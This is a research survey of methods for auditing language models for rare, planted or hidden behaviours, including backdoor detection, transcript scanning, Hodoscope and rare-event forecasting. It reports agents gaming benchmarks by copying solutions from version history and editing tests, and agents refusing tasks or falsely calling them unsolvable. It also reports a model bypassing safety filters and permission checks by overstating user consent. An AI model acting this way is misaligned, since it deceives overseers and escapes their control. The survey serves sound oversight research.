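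In ten models with planted behaviours, one study examined only the three features that each fine-tuned model used most relative to the original. In all ten, it found features that changed the planted behaviour when strengthened or weakened. One model picked up a hidden preference from training on sequences of numbers, and the inputs that most activated one of its features combined numbers with cats. Three features and their top inputs are few enough to examine in any audit. However, the method only matched a simpler one that analyses the difference in activations without a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

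Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with four others at once, because a comparison with only one can't show whether a feature is unusual or merely absent from that one model. They train one set of features on the four models, use it to reconstruct the new model's activations, and train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on what the reconstruction misses. To test this method, they planted three hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. In all six cases, the separate SAE's top-ranked feature corresponded to the planted objective. They also tried an ordinary SAE and a two-model crosscoder on one of the models, and neither ranked the planted objectives first.

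These successes may not carry over to behaviours that arise by accident. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how well interpretability methods work on models with planted behaviours depends strongly on how researchers trained those models.

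## Conversation logs and agent transcripts

The comparisons above used short replies to prompts that researchers had picked. An audit can also start from records of what a model has already done, such as conversations with users or agent transcripts. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Its transcript contains the instructions, the model's messages, and every tool call and its result.

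Conversation logs and agent transcripts are far longer than a prompt and a reply. According to Transluce, a research organisation that builds auditing tools, a single agent transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. A transcript of 200,000 tokens has roughly 150,000 words, which would take ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. A company may have millions of these records.

The event that matters in a transcript may be a single action, such as one command among hundreds that copies the answer from a file the agent shouldn't have opened. The final score won't show this, because the task counts as solved. An embedding of the whole transcript won't help much either, since one action among hundreds barely changes the embedding.

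### Searching for a behaviour that already has a name

If auditors know what they are looking for, a program can check every transcript for it. Inspect Scout, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Meridian Labs, does this with scanners. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scanner" to mean any automated method of detecting a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model that answers a question about each transcript. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools.

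Dubois and colleagues built a scanner for refusals after some agents did unexpectedly badly on computer security challenges. They read a few of the low-scoring transcripts and saw agents calling steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some of these cases but missed clear refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, which were no refusal, partial refusal, persistent refusal, and avoiding the task without openly refusing. On 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, the scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time. While reviewing the results, the researchers also found agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to the definition of avoidance.

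Transluce's tool, Docent, helps users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed rubric that a judge model applies to each transcript. In an early demonstration, Docent showed that an agent was trying to use software packages missing from its test environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate on the security benchmark InterCode from 68.6% to 78%. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also used language models to look for cheating in its evaluations because it had too many transcripts to review by hand.

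Reading only the flagged transcripts doesn't show what a scanner missed, so Dubois and colleagues recommend also checking a sample of the others. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and 90 of those 100 contain the behaviour an auditor is looking for. The auditor then reads 300 of the 9,900 unflagged transcripts at random and finds none that contain it. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain the behaviour. But 1% of 9,900 is 99, so the scanner could still have missed more cases than the 90 it found.

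A judge model can also fail to recognise the behaviour when shown it. *Hodoscope* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 judged a coding agent's use of `git log`, a command that lists a project's earlier and later versions. The agent had used it to find the official solution to its task, but the judge called the command "a routine investigation step". When asked again with a description of the trick, the judge flagged it at once. This was one action and one judge, but it illustrates why an auditor needs a way to notice behaviours that nobody has described yet.

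### Picking transcripts by their metadata

An auditor has to read some transcripts before writing a scanner, and Dubois and colleagues suggest several ways to choose them. The auditor can sample passes and failures separately, sample from each range of transcript lengths, and include tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results. Successful runs with very few steps deserve attention because the agent may have found a shortcut. Runs that nearly reached the step limit may indicate a broken tool or a badly designed task.

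An auditor can deliberately read extra conversations from any rare but important group. If 5% of conversations involve a mental health crisis, a random sample of 40 contains about two, which is too few to judge how the model handles them. For long records, the auditor can read only the start and end, or about five turns on either side of a moment of interest.

These rules take almost no resources to apply, but they miss cheating in runs with ordinary lengths and scores. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of the current advice on log analysis comes from informal experience rather than systematic comparisons.

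### How Hodoscope finds unnamed behaviours

Hodoscope looks for actions that are more common in one group of transcripts than in others. The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. The tool works as follows:

1. It splits each transcript into actions, each consisting of one use of a tool and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely purpose. The summary leaves out the names of files and libraries, so that searching for a function looks the same in any project.
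3. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
4. The program places all the actions on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a standard method that keeps similar items close together. It temporarily duplicates actions from smaller groups so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.
5. It measures how densely each group fills each part of the map and calculates the difference between groups.
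6. It shows the map with the distinctive areas in red, and ranks the actions for anyone who prefers a list.

The difference in density for group *g* at a point *p* on the map is

Δ_g(*p*) = f̂_g(*p*) − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ f̂_g′(*p*), summed over all groups *g′* other than *g*

*K* is the number of groups, and f̂_g(*p*) is the estimated density of group *g*'s actions around *p*. The program estimates this density by replacing each action with a small, smooth bump and adding up the bumps. It then scales the sum so that each group's density totals 1, and a group with 20,000 actions doesn't count for more than one with 1,000.

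Subtracting the average of the other groups can reveal a behavior that several groups share. Suppose 5 of 15 models exploit the same loophole equally often, and the others never do. For each of the five, the difference is still 71% of its own density (1 − 4/14). Jiang and colleagues, who compared models by their SAE features, instead subtracted the highest value among the other models. Under that rule, the difference for each of the five would be zero, and the loophole would not stand out for any model.

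The ranked list starts with the action in the most distinctive area. After that, the program repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

score(*i*) = *w*(Δ_g(*xᵢ*)) · min ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖, with the minimum taken over all actions *j* in *S*

The position of action *i* on the map is *xᵢ*, and *S* is the set of actions already chosen. The function *w* converts the density difference into a weight. The weight is from 0.1 to 1 if the area around the action is more crowded for group *g* than for the others, and from 0 to 0.1 if it is less crowded. The second factor is the distance to the nearest action already chosen. This combination is called density-weighted farthest-point sampling.

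For example, an action with a weight of 0.9 that lies 0.2 from a chosen action scores 0.18. An action with a weight of 0.3 that lies 1.5 away scores 0.45, so it comes next. The list therefore covers other parts of the map instead of showing the same behaviour twenty times.

### The loophole in Commit0

The benchmark Commit0 removes code from a software library and asks an agent to rewrite it. The maintainers had left the library's version history in place, so an agent could copy the original code from it. Nobody had reported this flaw before the Hodoscope team compared 15 models on the benchmark. On the map for MiniMax-M2.5, one distinctive cluster consisted of commands that browse the history. The researchers counted 163 such commands among the model's 940 actions.

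The team told the maintainers, who removed the history and tested the models again. Five models lost points:

| Model | Score with the history | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. In that case MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and each of the others lost two. A loss of two tasks could be partly chance, but a loss of five is hard to explain that way. MiniMax-M2.5's average running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it had to write the code itself. An auditor who looked for suspiciously quick successes might have found the same loophole, but would have needed some idea of how long a run should take without it.

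The other two tests concerned known faults. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with those on the original, solvable versions. Separate clusters appeared for editing the tests, adding special cases to the code and storing hidden information to satisfy the tests. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, the researchers compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models. iQuest's `git log` commands formed a visible cluster, although they were only 79 of its 4,006 actions.

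### What each step contributes

To measure the reading effort, the researchers wrote strict rules for what counted as misbehaviour, such as editing a test file. They then recorded how far down the list the first such action appeared. The table gives averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions:

| Ranking method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
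| Without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Spatial diversity alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, cheaper language and embedding models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method found the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. A reviewer would have to read the equivalent of less than 5% of one average transcript before reaching it.

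Comparing groups is the tool's central idea, but it made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, ranking actions by their local density within the target group alone worked about as well. Agents that cheat by repeating the same command produce a dense cluster, which can be found without comparing groups.

Selecting for spatial diversity alone means always choosing the action farthest from those already chosen, regardless of density. The paper describes this as worse than random selection on two benchmarks. The averages are worse on all three, although on Commit0 the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. Actions at the edges of the map are often just unusual, and the method picks few examples of a trick that is repeated in a tight cluster.

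The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where leaving them out moved the first case from 3rd to 31st place. Without them, actions tend to cluster by project vocabulary instead of by purpose. HDBSCAN did badly there even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its best setting for each benchmark. It was used to find actions that don't fit the other groups' clusters, but it couldn't distinguish a one-off oddity from a repeated pattern.

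### What Hodoscope can miss

Hodoscope needs a second group of transcripts for comparison. If a misbehaviour is equally common in every group, the density difference is close to zero and the ranking has little advantage over reading transcripts at random. A behaviour that occurs in only one or two transcripts may not form a visible cluster.

A distinctive action may also be harmless, since models can have different debugging habits. A person has to recognise the problem, and the measurements don't cover this step because a rule decided what counted as a hit. On ImpossibleBench, the first 20 actions contained an average of 1.2 clear cases, compared with 0.2 in random order. A reviewer who read only the list might take a single edited test for a mistake. On the map, the reviewer could click on neighbouring actions and see many more edited tests.

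The measurements also assume the reviewer is already looking at the right group. On Commit0, a reviewer who didn't suspect MiniMax-M2.5 would have to check the lists for up to 15 models, though reading the top action for each would still take only a few minutes.

Summarising transcripts by purpose can hide misbehaviour that lies in the details. If an agent inserts a subtle security hole, its transcript might get the same summary as thousands of honest edits, such as "edited a source file to fix a fault". Splitting transcripts into single actions also hides misbehaviour when each action is innocent and only the sequence is harmful.

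Only Hodoscope's developers have tested it as reviewers. They report that each discovery took them less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. They know the tool and have studied this kind of cheating, so they probably recognise it faster than an ordinary auditor would.

Processing the 11,855 actions from SWE-bench cost about $35, mostly for the summaries. At that rate, a million transcripts with 50 actions each would cost about $150,000. Using the cheaper models in the table would reduce this considerably. If the behaviour is likely to be common, an auditor could also start with a random sample of transcripts.

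Once Hodoscope has revealed a behaviour, an auditor can write a scanner for it. The researchers tested this by adding six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to a judge model's instructions. They set the threshold so that the judge wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. With the examples, GPT-4.1 caught 43.7% of the cheating runs, up from 36.3%. But the detection rate of a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 86.0% to 58.0%. The researchers suspect that the examples made it focus on particular tricks and rely less on its own reasoning. A scanner is therefore worth retesting after examples are added, even accurate ones.

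### Clustering for an overview

Auditors may want to know what a collection contains before they compare groups. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, provides an overview of conversations with users. A language model generates notes on attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and Clio embeds and clusters these notes. The model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. To protect privacy, Clio shows analysts descriptions of clusters instead of the conversations and leaves out clusters below a minimum size. It is therefore useful for finding common patterns of use, but its overview won't include a behaviour that appears in only a handful of conversations.

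For agents, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, automate a method from the social sciences. In grounded theory, researchers label incidents in their data, group the labels into categories, and keep collecting data until no new categories appear. The program, AutoTraceGT, does this with several language model agents:

1. One agent reads each transcript in a batch and labels what happens, with a short quotation as evidence for each label.
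2. Another groups the batch's labels into categories.
3. A third compares these with the categories from earlier batches and adds, merges or splits categories as needed.
4. The program takes another batch, and stops after two batches in a row have added almost no new categories.
5. A last agent writes an account of how the categories fit together.

Every category links back to the quotations behind it, so an auditor can go straight to the relevant passages.

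Lu and colleagues compared the categories with lists of failure types that experts had compiled from about 500 transcripts per benchmark. GPT-5 judged whether the two matched:

| Benchmark | Experts' failure types that AutoTraceGT recovered | AutoTraceGT's categories that matched the experts' list | Transcripts whose failure, as experts explained it, fits a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
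| GAIA (research questions) | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

Some of the unmatched categories describe real failures that the experts' lists don't cover, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and then carrying on as before. Others may be less useful, but the comparison doesn't show how many. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-5-mini, the model that produced the categories, so the two may describe failures in similar ways.

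The stopping rule works for common behaviours but not for rare ones. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 1,000 transcripts, two batches of 50 have a 9.5% chance of including it, so the program will usually stop without finding it. AutoTraceGT also merges new categories into existing ones when it can, which keeps the list short but may hide an unusual case.

A fixed list of categories makes it easier to compare agents. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 main actions, such as planning and retrieving information, and 120 detailed categories, and applies them to 100 transcripts from each of three agents. Carrying out commands accounted for 29.5% of one software agent's labelled behaviour and 17.3% of another's. The categories don't show whether an agent's work is legitimate. Looking up the answer in the version history and reading the manual would both be labelled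 as retrieving information.

### How Anthropic selects transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, shows how rare the relevant events can be. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, the company found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Even more rarely, the model started other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, too few to find by reading a few hundred at random. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only cases that monitoring caught.

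Anthropic has software review the records first. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated after-the-fact monitoring of internal use, training and evaluations. To test Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying and flattery.

A judge's score doesn't help much in choosing which transcripts to read if too many of them score high. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of the conversations scored 6 or higher for letting awareness of the test affect a choice. A cutoff of 6 would therefore leave 430 of every 1,000 conversations to read.

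For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's researchers used activations to choose transcripts for people to read. They built SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. They sampled transcripts from training, kept those whose activations were above the 99th percentile, clustered them and reviewed the clusters by hand. The clustering is essential because, in a sample of a million transcripts, the threshold alone would leave about 10,000 for one feature. But the clusters include only transcripts that strongly activated one of the chosen features, so reviewers would probably never see a behaviour unrelated to those concepts.

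## Inputs generated to show a rare behaviour

An auditor has to generate inputs when the pool is unlikely to contain the behaviour. If a behaviour appears in 1 of 1,000,000 inputs, a pool of 100,000 has a 90% chance of containing no example. The pool may also lack the conditions that trigger the behaviour, such as a secret phrase.

Even a very large pool of real conversations may not reveal the rarest behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes having an unreleased model continue realistic conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the estimates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but that the method can't reliably identify behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

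A behaviour can be rare for two reasons. Its overall frequency is

P(behaviour) = Σₓ P(*x*) · P(behaviour | *x*)

where P(*x*) is the probability that a user sends prompt *x*, and P(behaviour | *x*) is the share of replies to that prompt that show the behaviour. Perhaps few people send the prompts that cause it, or perhaps it turns up once in 10,000 replies to an ordinary prompt. An auditor can deal with unusual prompts by generating them, and with unusual replies by changing how the program samples from the model.

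### Realistic images at a chosen confidence

*Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) generates images on which a classifier has a level of confidence chosen by the auditor. An auditor can ask for ambiguous images, or for images that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

The method needs a definition of a realistic image. For scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, the researchers wrote the definition by hand. For handwritten digits and clothes, they trained a generative network, which turns random numbers into images. The program then draws images in proportion to

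P(*x*) · exp(−(*f*(*x*) − *t*)² / 2*σ*²)

Here P(*x*) measures how realistic image *x* is, *f*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence in the chosen class, *t* is the target confidence, and *σ* is the tolerance, set to 0.05. With a target of 1, the second factor is 0.61 for an image at 95% confidence and 0.0003 for one at 80%. Without a tolerance the search would stall, because almost no image has exactly the target confidence.

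The program samples the images using Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its simplest form, this method makes a small random change to the current image, keeps the change if the product above goes up, and sometimes keeps it if the product goes down. In the long run, how often it visits each image is proportional to that product.

To find confident errors, the researchers removed one class from the definition. If no scene contains a sphere, for example, any confident label of "one sphere" is a mistake. The program found a scene of cubes and cylinders for which the classifier was 97.1% confident of one sphere. Deleting a small red cylinder reduced the confidence to 0.1%, which identified that cylinder as the object responsible. The researchers also searched the ordinary test images for confident errors, but found few, and most of those were labelling mistakes. d'Eon and colleagues also ran into labelling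 mistakes among the highest-loss inputs.

A search of 500 steps through the scenes takes about half an hour on one graphics card. If it finds nothing, the classifier may still have inputs that produce the behaviour. The program found no digit that the classifier rated equally likely to be a 0 or a 7, perhaps because no realistic image looks like both. But it also rarely found ambiguous images of any kind when it used the sharper of two generative networks, and Booth and colleagues suspect that this network may make efficient sampling difficult.

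### Feature synthesis

Feature synthesis builds an input that strongly activates a chosen unit or feature. For an image, a program calculates how each pixel affects the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Text is harder because a token can't be adjusted slightly, only replaced. A program can try replacements and keep those that raise the activation, with a penalty for unnatural text. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving et al., 2025) suggests that Fluent Dreaming, a method of this kind that works on neurons, could easily extend to SAE features.

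Synthesised inputs could help an auditor study features that no input in the pool activates. If one of these features responds to a trigger phrase, a synthesised input might reveal part of the phrase. However, the texts that De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated for SAE features were too similar to show everything a feature responds to. It makes sense to use a synthesised input as a lead and then look for natural inputs that activate the same feature.

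An auditor can also optimise an input to avoid activating a particular representation. In *Interpretability*, a research agenda from its Alignment Project, AISI asks whether researchers could reword a test question so that it keeps its content but no longer activates the model's representation of being tested.

### Models that learn to write prompts

Auditors more often start from a description of a behaviour than from the network's internals, where feature synthesis starts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train an investigator model that takes a target response and generates a prompt likely to produce it. The trained investigator works for many target responses, so the auditor doesn't need a new search for each.

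The training maximises

*R* + *β*₁*H* − *β*₂*C*

The reward *R* is the average log-probability that the audited model gives the target response. *H* is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is higher when they are more varied. *C* is higher when the prompts are less fluent, meaning that the audited model gives them lower probability. *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the weights on variety and fluency.

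Training has four stages:

1. Send ordinary prompts to the audited model and record its responses.
2. Swap the two, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response.
3. Have the investigator write several prompts for each target, and train it to prefer those that make the target more likely.
4. Repeat the third stage with a penalty on prompts like the ones it already writes.

The swap works because getting a response from a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given response. It teaches the investigator to write prompts on the right topic, but those prompts don't reliably produce the target.

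The fourth stage corrects for the third, which narrows the range of prompts the investigator writes. In some runs, the investigator mostly learned to ask the audited model to repeat the target text, which works but reveals little about the model. On ordinary web text, the third stage cut the entropy from 0.90 to 0.40. Combining the investigators from all rounds raised it to 1.43, and the best prompt for each target also worked better than before.

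For a behaviour with no fixed wording, Li and colleagues write a rubric, which pairs a question about the response with the answer they want. One investigator writes a response that satisfies the rubric, and another writes a prompt to elicit that response. Training a single investigator to go straight from rubric to prompt worked much worse. With 25 attempts per target, the two-step version got the audited model to support 85% of a set of common misconceptions. The audited model, Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct, also judged its own responses, so that figure may include judging errors.

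Any search this thorough will also find weaknesses in its judge. In *WeirdChat* (2026), Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues searched for unexpected behaviours in six recent open-weight models. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people label transcripts the search found, and revised each judge's rubric until its verdicts consistently matched the labels.

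### The propensity bound

An investigator learns from differences in reward between prompts, and there are few such differences when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one prompt brings out a behaviour in 1 of 1,000 replies and another in 1 of 100. If the investigator sees 20 replies to each, there is an 80% chance that none of the 40 shows the behaviour. Both prompts then get a reward of zero, and the investigator can't tell that the second is the better one to build on.

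Transluce samples replies from a separate proposal model that readily shows the behaviour, then calculates how likely the audited model is to write each one. The program therefore doesn't have to wait for the audited model to produce such a reply. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, says that this method provides a smoother reward.

The resulting quantity is the propensity bound, or PRBO, which Chowdhury (2025) describes as a variational lower bound. In its simplest form, a bound of this type is

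log P(behaviour | *x*) ≥ average of [log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y*)]

where the average runs over replies *y* from the proposal model. The audited model writes reply *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *x*), and the proposal model writes it with probability *q*(*y*). This form assumes that every reply from the proposal model shows the behaviour. The inequality holds because the average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average.

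Suppose only two replies to a prompt count as the behaviour, and the audited model writes them with probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002, so the true probability of the behaviour is 0.001. If the proposal model writes each reply half the time, the bound is √(0.0016 × 0.0004), or 0.0008. If it writes the first reply 80% of the time and the second 20%, matching the audited model's proportions, the bound is exactly 0.001.

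Suppose a second prompt makes both replies ten times as likely. Its bound is then also ten times as high. The investigator can measure this improvement from a few proposal replies, and so learn which prompts make the behaviour more likely, even if the audited model has never shown it.

The bound can be far too low if the proposal model doesn't misbehave in the same way as the audited model, so a low value isn't reassuring. The calculation also needs the audited model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Transluce reports, in a summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page *3b1b Talent*, that it used the bound on open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The search found ordinary-seeming prompts that led some of these models to encourage self-harm.

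Researchers have also used proposals to estimate how often a fixed set of prompts leads to harm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that most safety tests look for harmful inputs and neglect the small chance of a harmful reply to any given input. According to *Predicting rare LLM failures*, their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing replies directly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) applies the idea to training, with a proposal that keeps finding a model's worst outputs as the model improves.

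### Amplifying what training changed

The methods so far need a description of the behaviour. Model diff amplification needs only the model before and after a round of training. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) defines it by the formula

logits_amplified = logits_after + *α*(logits_after − logits_before)

Logits are the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before turning those scores into probabilities. The program calculates the amplified logits, samples a token from them, adds the token to the text and repeats. The number *α* sets how far to exaggerate the change.

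Suppose the next token can only be A or B. Their logits are 10 and 2 before training, and 10 and 4 after. Training raises B's probability from 0.03% to 0.25%, which is still too small to notice in a few replies.

| *α* | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the trained model) | 10 | 4 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 11.9% |

The amplified probability of a token is proportional to *p*_after × (*p*_after / *p*_before)^*α*. Amplification therefore raises a token's probability only if training made the token more likely, and a token that was always rare stays rare. Small increases add up over the many tokens of a reply.

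Goodfire tested the method on small models in three situations:

| Situation | *α* | Behaviour in ordinary samples | Behaviour in amplified samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on medical advice, 5% of it bad, then asking about a troubled marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| The first 5% of a late stage of training, then a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A planted behaviour with a secret trigger, tested on prompts without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

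To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour in the first situation, an auditor needs nearly 30,000 replies without amplification and 89 with it.

Goodfire recommends the method for detecting behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. In the second situation, the model complied in 1 of 100 replies after that stage of training, so the amplified rate was four times even the final rate. A high *α* also makes the text incoherent, and a suitable value depends on how much the training changed the logits.

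In the third situation, amplification revealed the hidden behaviour but not the phrase that triggers it. It worked because traces of the planted behaviour appeared in replies to other prompts. Amplification might fail on a model that showed the behaviour only in response to the trigger. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a method that also amplifies differences between the logits of a fine-tuned model and its base.

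### Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a much smaller test to predict whether a behaviour that developers worry about will appear among millions of users. It relies on each query's elicitation probability, the share of replies to that query that show the behaviour. Measuring this probability can reveal a risk, such as a 0.001 chance of the behaviour, that a single harmless reply would not.

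The forecast works as follows:

1. Draw *m* queries, usually between 100 and 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n* to predict the highest score among *n* queries, and convert it back to a probability.

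The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. Under that assumption, −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.001. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further step gives the forecast:

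| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

The researchers tested forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all test sizes. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten.

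The total risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce a harmful reply. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%.

The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. This assumption fails if attackers adapt or people start using the model for something new. The forecast also assumes that the ten highest scores already belong to the extreme tail. If a behaviour depends on a kind of query that the test set lacks, those ten queries provide no information about it. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because measuring harmful replies in general requires many samples per query. In a smaller test that did sample replies, the forecasts correctly predicted in three out of four cases whether the worst query would exceed 50%.

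*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a program that estimates a small probability without extrapolating. RareTrap draws random prompts and keeps those with the most extreme replies, say the top 10%. It then makes variations of those prompts whose replies stay above the same cutoff, keeps the top 10% again, and continues until enough replies pass the target. If 30 of 100 replies pass after two such rounds, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. An ordinary search for failures would also find the extreme replies, but would not measure how probable they were.

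RareTrap used as few as 200 evaluations to produce estimates for excessively long or repetitive replies. However, it builds prompts by picking tokens through a random calculation, so users wouldn't write them. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

### What a model can be pushed into

The main objection to generated inputs is that they may show what someone can force a model to do rather than what it does in use. One commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* argues that, with enough optimisation, an input can make any language model produce almost any text. The commenter estimates that controlling the numbers that represent a single token is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. If so, finding an input that causes bad behaviour doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a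 safe one. Jones and colleagues add that optimisation can find cases too rare ever to come up, but can miss real ones if it searches in the wrong place.

A reply to this objection must consider both factors in the formula for overall frequency, which are how often a kind of input occurs and how often the model misbehaves on it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of its replies to a certain kind of question, and 1 in 1,000,000 messages asks such a question. A service with 100 million messages a day will then produce about 40 bad replies a day. If the 40% applies only to one exact paragraph that only the search program would produce, the expected number of bad replies is practically zero.

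A fluency term, like the one Li and colleagues use, rules out gibberish but not well-written prompts that no user would send. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of queries instead of single prompts. One model proposes a category, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, and another writes many queries that belong to it. Both learn from real user queries. A third model scores how badly the audited model's replies break a given principle, and a filter reduces the weight of queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. The category's score combines the results for all its queries, so one unusual prompt can't produce a high score by itself.

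Across seven models and 12 principles, this search consistently found categories of input that led to worse behaviour than those found by random sampling with the same number of queries. For example, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to get a reply about AI ruling humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. An auditor would be unlikely to guess that combination. Real users could easily produce it, though the search doesn't measure how many do.

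If the program has altered how the model writes its replies, the replies need a realism constraint too. *BLOOM-WILT* mixes the audited model's token probabilities with those of the same model under an instruction to show the behaviour. It then rules out any token whose probability under the unmodified model is below a fixed floor. In one test on a small Qwen model, the average score for how strongly the replies showed a harmful behaviour rose from 51% to 100%. The unmodified model gave the tokens in these replies an average probability of 56%, against 51% for replies without the mixing. The replies therefore read like the model's own, but the average token probability doesn't measure how often the unmodified model shows the behaviour. The conversations leading up to the replies were sometimes contrived.

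The most direct way to check how often a discovered prompt produces the behaviour is to send it to the unmodified model many times and count. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for more than 1,300 patterns in *WeirdChat*. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others nearly every time. In one harmless case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian. Resampling estimates how likely the behaviour is given the prompt, P(behaviour | *x*), but not how likely the prompt itself is, P(*x*). Schwettmann acknowledges this gap in Transluce's search methods and suggests measuring behaviours on real user data or building realistic simulated users.

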